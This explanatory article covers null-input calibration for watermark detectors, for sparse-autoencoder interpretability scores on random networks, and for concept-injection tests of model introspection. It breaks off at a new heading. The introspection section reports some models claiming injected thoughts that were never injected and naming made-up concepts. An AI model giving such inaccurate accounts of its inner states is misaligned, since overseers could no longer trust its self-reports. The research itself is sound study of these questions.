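For LLaDA, the shift makes false positives rarer. A bell curve with the mean and standard deviation of natural text would exceed 4 about 0.002% of the time. The 500 texts can't confirm a rate that low, since zero false reports gives an upper bound of 0.74%, more than 200 times the predicted 0.003%. (This is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, slightly looser than the one-sided bound for zero false reports.)

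For Dream, by contrast, the predicted rate is too low. Three of the 300 texts produced false reports, a rate of 1% with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Even the lower end of that interval is more than 60 times the predicted rate.

The direction depends on arbitrary details of the watermark. If the rule for LLaDA required the two class numbers to leave a remainder of 1 when divided by three, the mean score of natural text would be +0.24. Arabi and colleagues chose a remainder of 0 because unwatermarked text satisfied it least often under their key. When they tried eight other keys, 0 was the best choice for only one. A tester therefore has to repeat the calibration for each key and each model.

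A test on random tokens would have missed even a serious design flaw. When Arabi and colleagues also tried clustering tokens with similar meanings into the same class, the false positive rate on unwatermarked text rose to 30.5% with three classes. Random tokens would still have scored correctly, because when tokens are independent and the classes are equal, one pair in three fits the rule no matter how the tokens are grouped. Random tokens are a good test of the formula and the code that computes it, but they are an under-matched null for the texts a detector will be used on, because they lack the correlations that shuffling also destroys.

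Mean scores also differed between kinds of natural text, at −0.42 for the 2,000 web texts and −0.71 for 200 texts that LLaDA wrote without the watermark. A threshold set to flag 1% of LLaDA's unwatermarked output would therefore probably flag more than 1% of human writing, which matters if the detector is mainly used to check whether a person wrote something.

### Repeated phrases

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' design avoids most of this trouble by drawing a new split for each preceding token. Even when two words often occur together, whether the second is green after the first is random. Repeated pairs are still a problem because the detector gives them the same colour every time. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the full name gains a green token with each mention.

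Suppose that one pair accounts for 20 of the 200 tokens in the earlier example, and no other pair repeats. Under half of all keys, those 20 tokens are all green, ten more than expected. Across all keys, the chance of exceeding *z* = 4 rises from 0.003% to about 0.16%, roughly fifty times the predicted rate. A test on random tokens would not reveal this either, because the chance that any pair repeats in 200 random tokens from LLaDA's vocabulary of 126,464 is about one in a million.

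Early studies checked for false positives on only about 500 unwatermarked texts. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) ran a million tests on each version of the detector, scoring 100,000 Wikipedia texts in many languages under ten keys each. The false positive rates were far higher than those predicted from the *z*-score. One ordinary entry about a genus of insects, in which the same formatting tokens recur, got a *p*-value of 10⁻²¹.

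They first replaced the bell curve, which is inaccurate for short texts, with the exact binomial distribution of the number of green tokens. This narrowed the gap between the measured and predicted rates but did not close it. They then counted each combination of context and token only once, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues had suggested. With both corrections, the measured rates matched the predicted ones, except for a slight excess when the watermark used one fixed green list for the whole text.

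*ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) measured the effect of repetition in five collections of human text. Its watermark works on bytes, so one detector can serve models with different vocabularies. The key and the preceding eight bytes give each byte a score between 0 and 1, and these scores should average 1/2 without a watermark. For *m* independent scores with average *ū*, the *z*-score is √(12*m*)(*ū* − 1/2), because a uniform score has a variance of 1/12. The table compares treating every occurrence as independent with keeping one copy of each combination of a byte and its eight-byte context. The predicted share of *z*-scores above 2 is 2.28%.

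| Human text | Standard deviation, all occurrences | *z* > 2, all occurrences | Standard deviation, repeats removed | *z* > 2, repeats removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages (C4) | 1.03 | 2.7% | 0.99 | 2.0% |
| English Wikipedia | 1.00 | 2.4% | 0.97 | 2.2% |
| English answers to questions (LFQA) | 1.05 | 3.0% | 1.01 | 2.4% |
| Chinese web pages (mC4) | 1.33 | 5.1% | 0.98 | 1.9% |
| German web pages (mC4) | 1.14 | 4.0% | 0.98 | 2.1% |

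Wang and Li also derive why removing repeats helps. If combination *i* occurs *A*ᵢ times in a text with *N* occurrences in total, the variance of the uncorrected *z*-score is

Σᵢ *A*ᵢ² / *N*.

The variance equals 1 when nothing repeats and is larger otherwise. In the example with one pair repeated 20 times, it is (180 + 400)/200, or 2.9. Keeping one copy of each combination leaves only independent scores, so the variance returns to 1. Discarding the repeats weakens detection only slightly. If the watermark raises the expected score of every combination equally, counting the repeats can't increase the expected *z*-score once the detector allows for the extra variance. Repeated phrases also tend to be predictable, which leaves the watermark few choices to influence.

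False positives exceed the predicted rate by a larger factor at strict thresholds. With repeats counted, 0.48% of the Chinese scores exceeded 4, about 150 times the predicted rate. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.33 would put only 0.13% of scores above 4, so a minority of very repetitive pages probably produced most of the false positives.

Chinese characters mostly take three bytes each, so an eight-byte context covers fewer than three Chinese characters but eight English letters. Shorter contexts recur more often, which may explain the Chinese result. That doesn't explain the German result, because most German letters take one byte. The Chinese and German texts came from mC4, a multilingual web collection that supplied none of the English texts. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of language from that of the corpus, and a tester who wants a rate for German news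 articles needs to score such articles.

### How many texts a strict threshold needs

With repeats removed, none of Wang and Li's scores exceeded 4. They used five keys to score 1,000 documents from each English collection and 1,500 from each of the others, which gave 30,000 scores. Even if all the scores were independent, the upper bound on the false positive rate would be 0.01%, about three times the predicted rate.

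Showing that a detector's false-report rate is at most 0.003% requires about 100,000 null texts with no false reports. A detector whose true rate is exactly 0.003% would usually fail this test, because it would produce three false reports on average in that many texts. Estimating the rate to within about 20% requires around 100 false reports, which at a rate of 0.003% means more than three million texts.

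Fernandez and colleagues ran a million tests, which should yield about 30 false reports at this threshold, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third. They also report close agreement at rates below one in a million, but the expected number of false reports there is at most one, so the support comes from the mathematics of the corrected test. Each text appears ten times in the million tests, so an unusually repetitive text is counted ten times.

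Most testers can't collect millions of texts, but they can check the mean and standard deviation with a few hundred. Dream's average of 1.07 over 300 texts is about 17 standard errors from zero, so the prediction clearly fails. However, a small sample is much less likely to include the rare, repetitive pages that cause most of the trouble at strict thresholds.

The null texts also have to go through the whole checking procedure. A green-list detector needs the tokenizer of the model that wrote the text, and someone who doesn't know the model may try several. Wang and Li scored human texts with six tokenizers and set the threshold for each to flag 1% of the texts. Depending on the watermark, 5.4–5.8% of the texts exceeded at least one threshold, close to the 5.85% expected from six independent tests. Dividing the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tokenizers corrects for this,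 but the detector then catches fewer watermarked texts.

### When human text may carry the watermark

Human text works as a null only if it is known to be free of the watermark under test. This was easy to ensure with C4, which dates from 2019, but it is harder with recent writing. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text worldwide to comply with EU law, and that several other providers would also introduce watermarks. Light proofreading by Claude leaves little or no watermark, but a translation carries it throughout, so an article with a human byline could be watermarked.

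When a detector's threshold is strict, even a few watermarked texts in the human sample can greatly inflate the measured false positive rate. If one in 1,000 supposedly human texts carries a detectable watermark, the measured rate is at least 0.1%, more than 30 times the predicted 0.003%. Only text watermarked with the detector's own key has this effect. According to Anthropic, other providers would use different keys, so their models' output remains a valid null for Claude's detector.

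Outsiders have no easy way to screen a collection for watermarked text. In *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, Stellman (2026) reported in November that Claude was marking much of its text but that most people could not test for the mark. Outsiders can use older writing instead, though it may differ from current writing in topic or format.

Someone who controls the detector can do better by changing the key and leaving the text alone. No text can carry the watermark of a key that no model has used. Scoring recent documents under such a key keeps their language, topics and repeated phrases and removes only the link between text and key. Fernandez and colleagues used ten keys this way in their tests, and Wang and Li used five. However, the result is an average over keys, and TANGO's scores on natural text varied from key to key. The provider therefore still needs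 text known to be unwatermarked to check the key in use.

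## Interpretability tools applied to untrained networks

Researchers who look for concepts inside a neural network can keep the text and the analysis the same and replace the network with one that has learned nothing. The untrained network is the null input, the analysis is the system under test, and the target structure is something a network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists earlier studies in which saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to an output, still looked plausible after researchers had randomised the network's weights, and in which probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values, recovered information from random networks.

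Most recent tests concern the *sparse autoencoder*. When a language model reads a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. One number usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't read off concepts one number at a time. The *superposition hypothesis* explains this by supposing that a network stores more concepts than it has numbers. Each concept is a direction in the space of activations, and only a few are active at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions by approximating the activations *x* as

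*x* ≈ *b* + Σⱼ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ,

where *d*ⱼ is a direction, *z*ⱼ is its strength and *b* is a constant. An *encoder* computes the strengths from *x*, and a *decoder* holds the directions. Training adjusts both so that the sum comes close to *x* while nearly all the strengths are zero. Each *j* is a *latent*, and a latent fires when its strength is above zero.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, too many to label by hand, so researchers use language models for *automated interpretability*:

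1. Collect the passages on which a latent fires most strongly.
2. Have a language model write a short explanation of what they have in common.
3. Give a second model the explanation and new passages, and have it predict where the latent fires.

The score measures how accurate these predictions are. In *detection* scoring, the second model picks out the passages that contain a token on which the latent fires. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the latent fires on the marked tokens.

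### Trained and random networks with similar scores

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It compared the trained networks with four altered versions, each with changed weights, changed *embeddings* (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input), or both.

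| Version | Weights of the layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Initial network | As they were before training | Random, one fixed vector per token |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with each matrix's learned mean and variance | Random, one fixed vector per token |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Random, with each matrix's learned mean and variance | Learned |
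| Fresh-embedding control | Learned | A new random vector at every occurrence of a token |

For each version, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of several layers and scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each. On the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the fresh-embedding control was near chance. Detection results were similar. For some of the models, they also trained the autoencoders on ten times as much text, and the pattern did not change.

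The two re-randomised networks resembled the trained one more closely than the initial network did, especially in the overall size of the latents' activity. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because weights change in scale during training, and their resampling preserves the final scale. A tester who used only the initial network might therefore attribute a difference to learning when it comes from larger weights. Resampling still removes the correlations between weights, much as shuffling a time series removes its order.

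Fuzzing is a noisy measure of individual latents. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time, and calculated how much of the variance in scores came from stable differences between latents. When they only reworded the explanations, the share was 24% and 27% for fuzzing on the two language models they tested, and 82% and 93% for detection. When they took the passages from a different text collection, the share was 8% and 2% for fuzzing, and 15% and 41% for detection.

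Scores averaged over many latents vary less than scores for individual latents. On one of the models, the mean detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections. The comparison between trained and random networks uses these averages, so the noise is a bigger problem for claims about particular latents. Heap and colleagues print five example passages for one latent from a network with random layers, and all five contain words such as "haunted" and "undaunted". The latent's explanation concerns the token "ol", yet its fuzzing score is 0.926, where chance is 0.5. The latent may also fire on "ol" in other passages, or the scoring model may often be able to spot the correct marks without a correct explanation.

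### What a random network passes on

The random networks and the fresh-embedding control test different things. In a random network, every occurrence of "record" enters as the same vector, and the random layers turn it into similar activations. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent that fires on "record", and an explanation that mentions the word is true. In the control, each occurrence enters as a new random vector, so no latent can detect the word.

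If the target structure is any regular link between a latent and the text, a random network is a poor null because it already contains such links. The fresh-embedding control is then the right one, and the scoring procedure passes. If the target is a concept that the network learned, random networks are the better null, because the fresh-embedding control lacks the word identities that produce false reports. Researchers who use these scores to show that they have found a model's concepts are making a claim about what the network learned.

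Heap and colleagues give two possible reasons why structure in text survives random layers. Suppose that the input is a mixture of a few active causes *z*, so that *x* = *Dz* plus a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* plus transformed noise,

which is a mixture of the same causes along new directions. A sparse autoencoder can look for those directions as easily as for the old ones. The other possibility is that random layers create sparse structure themselves. When Heap and colleagues passed plain Gaussian noise through a small random network, its output was almost as easy to reconstruct from a few latents as the output for an input with real sparse causes. They leave open which of the two matters more in language models.

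The first explanation fits one case in which random and trained networks did differ. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders recovered meaningful structure from chess games far better when the network was trained. Unlike a word, which is already in the input as a single token that appears occasionally, a knight fork is a relation between several pieces. The input has no single token for a fork that a random network could pass on, so finding a fork with an autoencoder is better evidence of learning than finding a word.

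Small networks are another exception. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks scored lower in small models, such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. A tester therefore can't assume that a null result from a small model holds for a large one.

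### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the latents from random networks to be simpler, even if they scored as well. To measure this, they took the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and worked out what share *p*ᵥ of its total activity fell on each token *v*. The *token entropy* is

*H* = −Σᵥ *p*ᵥ log *p*ᵥ.

Entropy is zero if the latent fires on only one token, and it grows as the activity spreads over more tokens. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. In the control, it was high throughout because the latents fired on unrelated tokens.

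High entropy alone is therefore not evidence of learning. The two measures need to be interpreted together, as some of the latents printed in the paper show. The random network here is the variant that kept its learned embeddings.

| Network | Layer | What the latent fires on | Token entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 4 | "black" | 0.096 | 0.993 |
| Trained | 20 | Parts of surnames, such as "Dunham" and "Jolie" | 0.639 | 0.900 |
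| Random | 16 | "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| Random | 4 | The letters "scar", as in "Oscar" and "scarred" | 0.347 | 0.620 |
| Control | 0 | No evident pattern | 0.556 | 0.503 |

In the random networks, latents with higher entropy generally had lower scores. This relation was weaker in the trained network, where some latents, like the one for surnames, had both high entropy and high scores. A latent that fires on many different tokens and still has an accurate explanation is hard to attribute to word identity alone. Heap and colleagues caution that entropy is not a direct measure of abstractness. Entropy would also miss some learning, since a trained network may have latents as simple as the one for "black".

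### Randomising the tool instead of the network

A tester can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three restricted versions alongside ordinary autoencoders:

- *Frozen decoder*: the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at or above 0.8.
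- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's weights stay random, so training can change only the thresholds for firing and the decoder.

They compared the versions on several measures. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. *Sparse probing* finds the latent most closely associated with a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and measures how accurately that latent alone can classify texts. *Causal editing* replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

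The paper's headline figures are 0.87 for the restricted version and 0.90 for the ordinary version on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The restricted figures come from different versions, because each comparison uses the one that scored best on that measure. The table gives results for one common type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

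| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

None of the restricted versions matches the ordinary one on every measure. On the last two measures, the gaps look smaller than they are because the baseline is about 0.5 rather than zero. Guessing scores 0.5 in sparse probing. In causal editing, an edit that changed nothing would also score about 0.5, because it would fail the first half of the test and pass the second. The frozen decoder keeps 87% of the ordinary version's lead over this baseline in sparse probing, but only about a quarter of it in causal editing.

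On Llama-3-8B, similar causal editing scores are weak evidence that two autoencoders are equally good, because the test barely separates a useless autoencoder from an ordinary one. One frozen-decoder version reproduced none of the variation in the activations and scored exactly 0.5 in sparse probing, yet it scored 0.485 in causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the ordinary version.

Ordinary autoencoders also did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are equal. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard measures is not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful directions, and they say explicitly that they are not rejecting autoencoders in general.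 Their conclusion holds despite these objections, but most of the results do not support their claim that the baselines "match" ordinary autoencoders.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated each measurement five times, with different random seeds, on one finished autoencoder from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Two single measurements had to differ by at least 0.016 for interpretability and 0.035 for sparse probing before the difference was reliable. The headline gap of 0.03 would therefore be reliable for interpretability, if Korznikov and colleagues' slightly different scoring is about as noisy, but not for sparse probing. For causal editing, scores varied by about 0.04 to 0.05 across Korznikov and colleagues' own training runs, so the restricted version's lead of 0.01 is not reliable.

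### Whether a partly trained baseline is structureless

All three restricted versions still learn something. In the two with a restricted decoder, the encoder, which determines when each latent fires, trains freely. Interpretability and sparse probing scores depend only on when latents fire. High scores for these two versions therefore show only that the scores are insensitive to the decoder's directions, not that random firing patterns look meaningful.

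The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. A direction whose cosine with its starting point is 0.8 can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 activations per layer, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a latent has practically no chance of starting within 0.8 of any given concept's direction, but a latent that reaches a cosine of 0.6 with that direction has learned a good deal about the concept. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. This supports their view that a decoder can score well on causal editing without well-learned directions.

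The frozen encoder is the cleanest null of the three. Its interpretability was much worse, with roughly 30% of latents scoring above 0.7. If a tester counts any such latent as a report, the null report rate is about 30%. But the network underneath is still trained, so a random combination of its learned activations can follow a learned concept, and sparse probing picks the best of 73,728 such combinations. The frozen encoder is therefore a fair null only for what the encoder has learned, because what the network has learned can still affect the result.

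The same reasoning applies to networks saved partway through training, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists among the possible nulls. Comparing such a network with the finished one can show whether a finding depends on later training. But finding the same concept in both would not show that the concept is spurious, because the partly trained network has already learned a lot.

Partly trained systems are more useful as graded positive controls, since a good measure should rise as training continues. Chanin saved each of four autoencoders at 28 points during training and ran the standard measures on every saved version. Two of these measures involve deleting the latents most associated with a concept and checking how a classifier responds. When 500 latents were deleted, scores on both measures fell as training continued.

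### Planting concepts that the tool should find

Artificial activations provide a stricter positive control, because the tester knows every direction in them. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents, and counted a direction as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

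When all directions were equally common, TopK, which allows a fixed number of latents to fire on each input, recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions, so the task was possible. One of the other three types recovered only 3, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as seems true in real networks, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Some of the directions appeared less than once in 100,000 activations, which makes them hard for any method to learn.

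In these tests, the detection rate, *d*, can be very low even when the reconstruction looks good. The exact rates may not carry over to language models because, unlike real concepts, the artificial directions were active independently of one another. TopK also had no clear advantage over its frozen versions on real activations.

### Testing a finding against many random networks

A single random network shows that a tool can produce false reports. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal test that uses many. The tester chooses a measure of how well an explanation fits, computes it for the real network, and then repeats the whole analysis on *B* null networks. If *k* of them do at least as well as the real one, the *p*-value is

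*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

With 19 null networks, the smallest possible *p*-value is 5%, as with 19 surrogates of a time series. The null networks need not be entirely random. A tester can re-randomise a single block of layers to test whether the finding depends on that block, or keep the network and shuffle the labels. A tester can also rotate the activations at random. This suits claims about individual neurons, but it should make no difference to a sparse autoencoder, because its encoder and decoder can rotate with the activations.

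The paper applies the test to probes, with 100 random networks in each case. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, told positive from negative film reviews far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks significantly. Much of the information about a word's part of speech is already in its embedding and survives the random layers, so comparing with guessing credits the network with information that was in its input.

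In the third case, the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The null networks kept the learned embeddings but had random layers after them. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes on the last random layer explained about 38%. The trained network's later layers did clearly better than the random ones, so it had learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contain. Comparing the trained network only with guessing would not have separated the contribution of the later layers from that of the embeddings.

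Rejecting this null hypothesis means only that the trained network differs from random ones on the chosen measure. Training is already known to change the network, so the size of the difference matters more than the *p*-value. The difference can also come from something other than the proposed concept, such as the scale of the weights.

### Why passing the test does not make an explanation unique

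Two incompatible explanations of a network's behaviour can both pass a comparison with random networks. Suppose a network has two pathways, A and B, and either is enough to produce the behaviour. One researcher switches off everything except A, sees that the behaviour survives, and concludes that A is the mechanism. Another does the same with B. Random networks do not show the behaviour, so both explanations pass easily. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help if the two pathways are equally simple.

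*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a case of this kind and calls the explanation *non-identifiable* because the evidence fits both candidates. More data of the same kind would also fit both, but a different experiment can help. The behaviour survives when either A or B is switched off alone, so the network does not depend on either one specifically. Each pathway is sufficient on its own.

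The paper distinguishes this problem, which mainly affects methods that intervene on a network, from a second one that mainly affects probes and autoencoders. In the second problem, many different models predict the same activations equally well, and the remedy is to restrict in advance which explanations are allowed. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that remain in either case.

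According to the paper, researchers who object that a network does implement a particular algorithm, which better methods will eventually find, still need evidence that singles that algorithm out. The problem also occurs in practice. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched very small networks and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even among those that were accurate and as small as possible.

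### Reproducibility across training seeds

A simple check on uniqueness for autoencoders is to retrain them from a different random start. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using the same data in the same order. For each latent in one reference autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders had a latent with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

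About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable share fell sharply and most latents were unstable, across a wide range of similarity thresholds. Automated interpretability was a much weaker check, since latents from the random network could still get high detection scores. The latents may be unstable because a random network has many word directions of about equal value, and each autoencoder, with fewer latents than there are words, learns a different subset.

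This comparison covers one network architecture, and the stable share also varies a great deal between trained networks.

| Trained network and layer | Type of autoencoder | Latents | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 7 | TopK | 16,384 | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | Older type with a penalty on activity | 16,384 | 81% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | TopK | 65,536 | 48% | 2% |
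| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | TopK | 65,536 | 32% | 47% |

A stable share of 32% therefore doesn't prove that a network is untrained, and a tester needs a random network for each setup. A high share doesn't guarantee quality either. The older type of autoencoder is the most stable in the table but explains less of the variance than TopK. A method that is always biased toward the same kind of answer will reproduce it whether or not other answers fit equally well.

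These results also bear on Korznikov and colleagues' suggestion that autoencoders do well while barely moving from their random starts. They checked one autoencoder after 5% and 10% of training and found that most of its improvement had already happened, while many of its directions were still close to where they began. If directions stayed that close until the end of training, autoencoders with different starts would share few of them. Any direction that two autoencoders both learned from the data could contribute at most 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, to the cosine between their latents, which is far below 0.7. But on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, about half the latents of Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders reappeared in nearly every run, so those latents must have moved far from their starts. The two groups used different types of autoencoder, so their results may not conflict directly. Still,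 the comparison suggests that the soft-frozen decoder poorly represents what a fully trained autoencoder has learned, even where their scores are similar.

Unstable latents in a trained network are not simply false reports, because those from different runs lie largely in the same region of activation space, which has fewer dimensions than the region the stable ones occupy. Their explanations tend to be more superficial, however. The word "substring" appears in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents, and GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from the explanations alone with 88% accuracy. Removing unstable latents also damages the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

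Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 known directions lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each run found roughly the right plane but described it with different directions, because many sets of directions can describe the points in a plane. A tester who discarded every latent that failed to reappear would have discarded real structure along with the arbitrary choice of directions.

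## Language models asked whether a thought was injected

The tools in the last section read a network's activations from outside. Researchers can also ask a language model about its own activations, which makes the model the system under test. Its answers are hard to check because language models learn from text full of people describing their thoughts, so a model can fluently describe an inner state that does not exist.

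Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, dealt with this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by creating the inner state. The method, *concept injection*, needs a vector that represents a word such as "bread". To get one, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. The resulting vector *v* represents bread in the sense that adding enough of it makes the model talk about bread.

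In the test, a researcher tells the model that some trials will include an injected "thought", then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. On injected trials, a program replaces the activations *h* at one layer with

*h* + *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength. It does this from just before the question until the end of the answer. On control trials the conversation is the same and the program adds nothing. The target structure is the injection, so the control trials are the null inputs.

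Lindsey counted a success only if the answer was coherent, claimed an injection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could notice that it had started writing about bread, for example, and infer that bread had been injected. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the nine released Claude models claimed an injection in 100 control trials, which puts the rate of false reports below about 3%. Trying many layers and strengths usually exaggerates a detection rate, but it can't explain this one, because if injections had no effect, the model would have answered no on nearly every injected trial at every setting.

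Base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, often claimed injections on control trials, and none did better on injected trials than on control trials. Some "helpful-only" variants of Claude, which Anthropic trains not to refuse requests, also had high rates of false reports. When the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 reported a thought that nobody had injected, it most often named "apple" or "elephant".

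### Is a random vector a null input?

Lindsey also injected vectors in random directions. Opus 4.1 detected these only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, whereas concept vectors worked well at strength 2. Even then, it reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

If the question is whether someone changed the activations, the nine reports are correct and the random vectors are a weak positive control. If the question is whether someone injected a concept, all nine are false. On these trials, and on trials with reversed concept vectors, Opus 4.1 named words such as "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania", with no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made up the words, but thinks it may still have detected the injection.

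Good evidence supports treating the two parts of the answer separately. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen often claimed an injection and then named the wrong concept. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. In another experiment, they stopped the injection at the end of the question. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at the middle or later layers. They conclude that the models detect a disturbance without reliable access to its content. If they are right, a random vector is a positive control for detection and a null input for naming.

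Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used random vectors to test whether any disturbance would make a model report an injection. They injected a concept into the first exchange of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removed the vector, and asked about the injection. They measured the probability that the next word was "yes" rather than sampling answers. With a prompt that explained how a model might detect injections, concept vectors raised this probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random noise of the same length as the concept vectors (*norm-matched* noise) hardly changed it.

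This rules out that adding any vector of that length produces a yes, but the control would need to match more than length. A layer's activations have thousands of dimensions and tend to vary much more along some directions than others. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so much of it may lie along ones that barely affect later layers. The noise could then disturb the network less than a concept vector of equal length, which would make it an under-matched null.

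### Wording and false reports

Lindsey's finding of no false reports in control trials applies to one prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, the model answered yes on 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of the 50 trials with one. So it might have given nearly half of its yes answers on injected trials even without the injection. Only 2 of the 50 injected trials produced an answer that seemed related to the injected concept.

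*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) tested seven prompts on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. Three of the prompts produced no false reports on either model, including one that understated the injection rate and told the model to be cautious. A prompt that only asked whether the model noticed anything unusual produced more false reports and fewer correct ones, as did a prompt that described an injection as something "on the tip of your tongue". Gemma made no false reports when the team swapped or removed the speaker labels, but it falsely reported injected thoughts when the prompt presented the exchange as a story, or as a dialogue between a researcher named Alice and an AI named Bob.

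Pearson-Vogel and colleagues varied the text that came before the question.

| Model | Prompt | Study | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Explains injections | Lindsey | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Asks about "anything unusual" | Lindsey | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Explains injections | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Also argues that models can introspect | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 0.8% |
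| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Also includes a poetic text about attention | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Also argues that models can introspect | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 97% |

The prompt text that worked best for Qwen under this explanation made the test useless for Llama. The accuracy that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report implies that Llama said yes on about 73% of injected trials, which is less often than it did on untouched ones. A tester who reused the prompt on Llama and assumed that Qwen's null report rate of 0.8% still applied would have mistaken that 73% for an excellent result.

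The same sensitivity appears in models that accept images. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes adding a direction to a model's activations to make it report injections more readily. Under one prompt, the model then gave one false alarm on 12 neutral images. Under the study's standard prompt, the same direction raised the false alarm rate to 83%, and the thoughts the model reported included "apple" and "happiness". With only 12 images, the true rate under the first prompt could be above a third, but the two prompts clearly differ.

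### Prompts that imitate an injection

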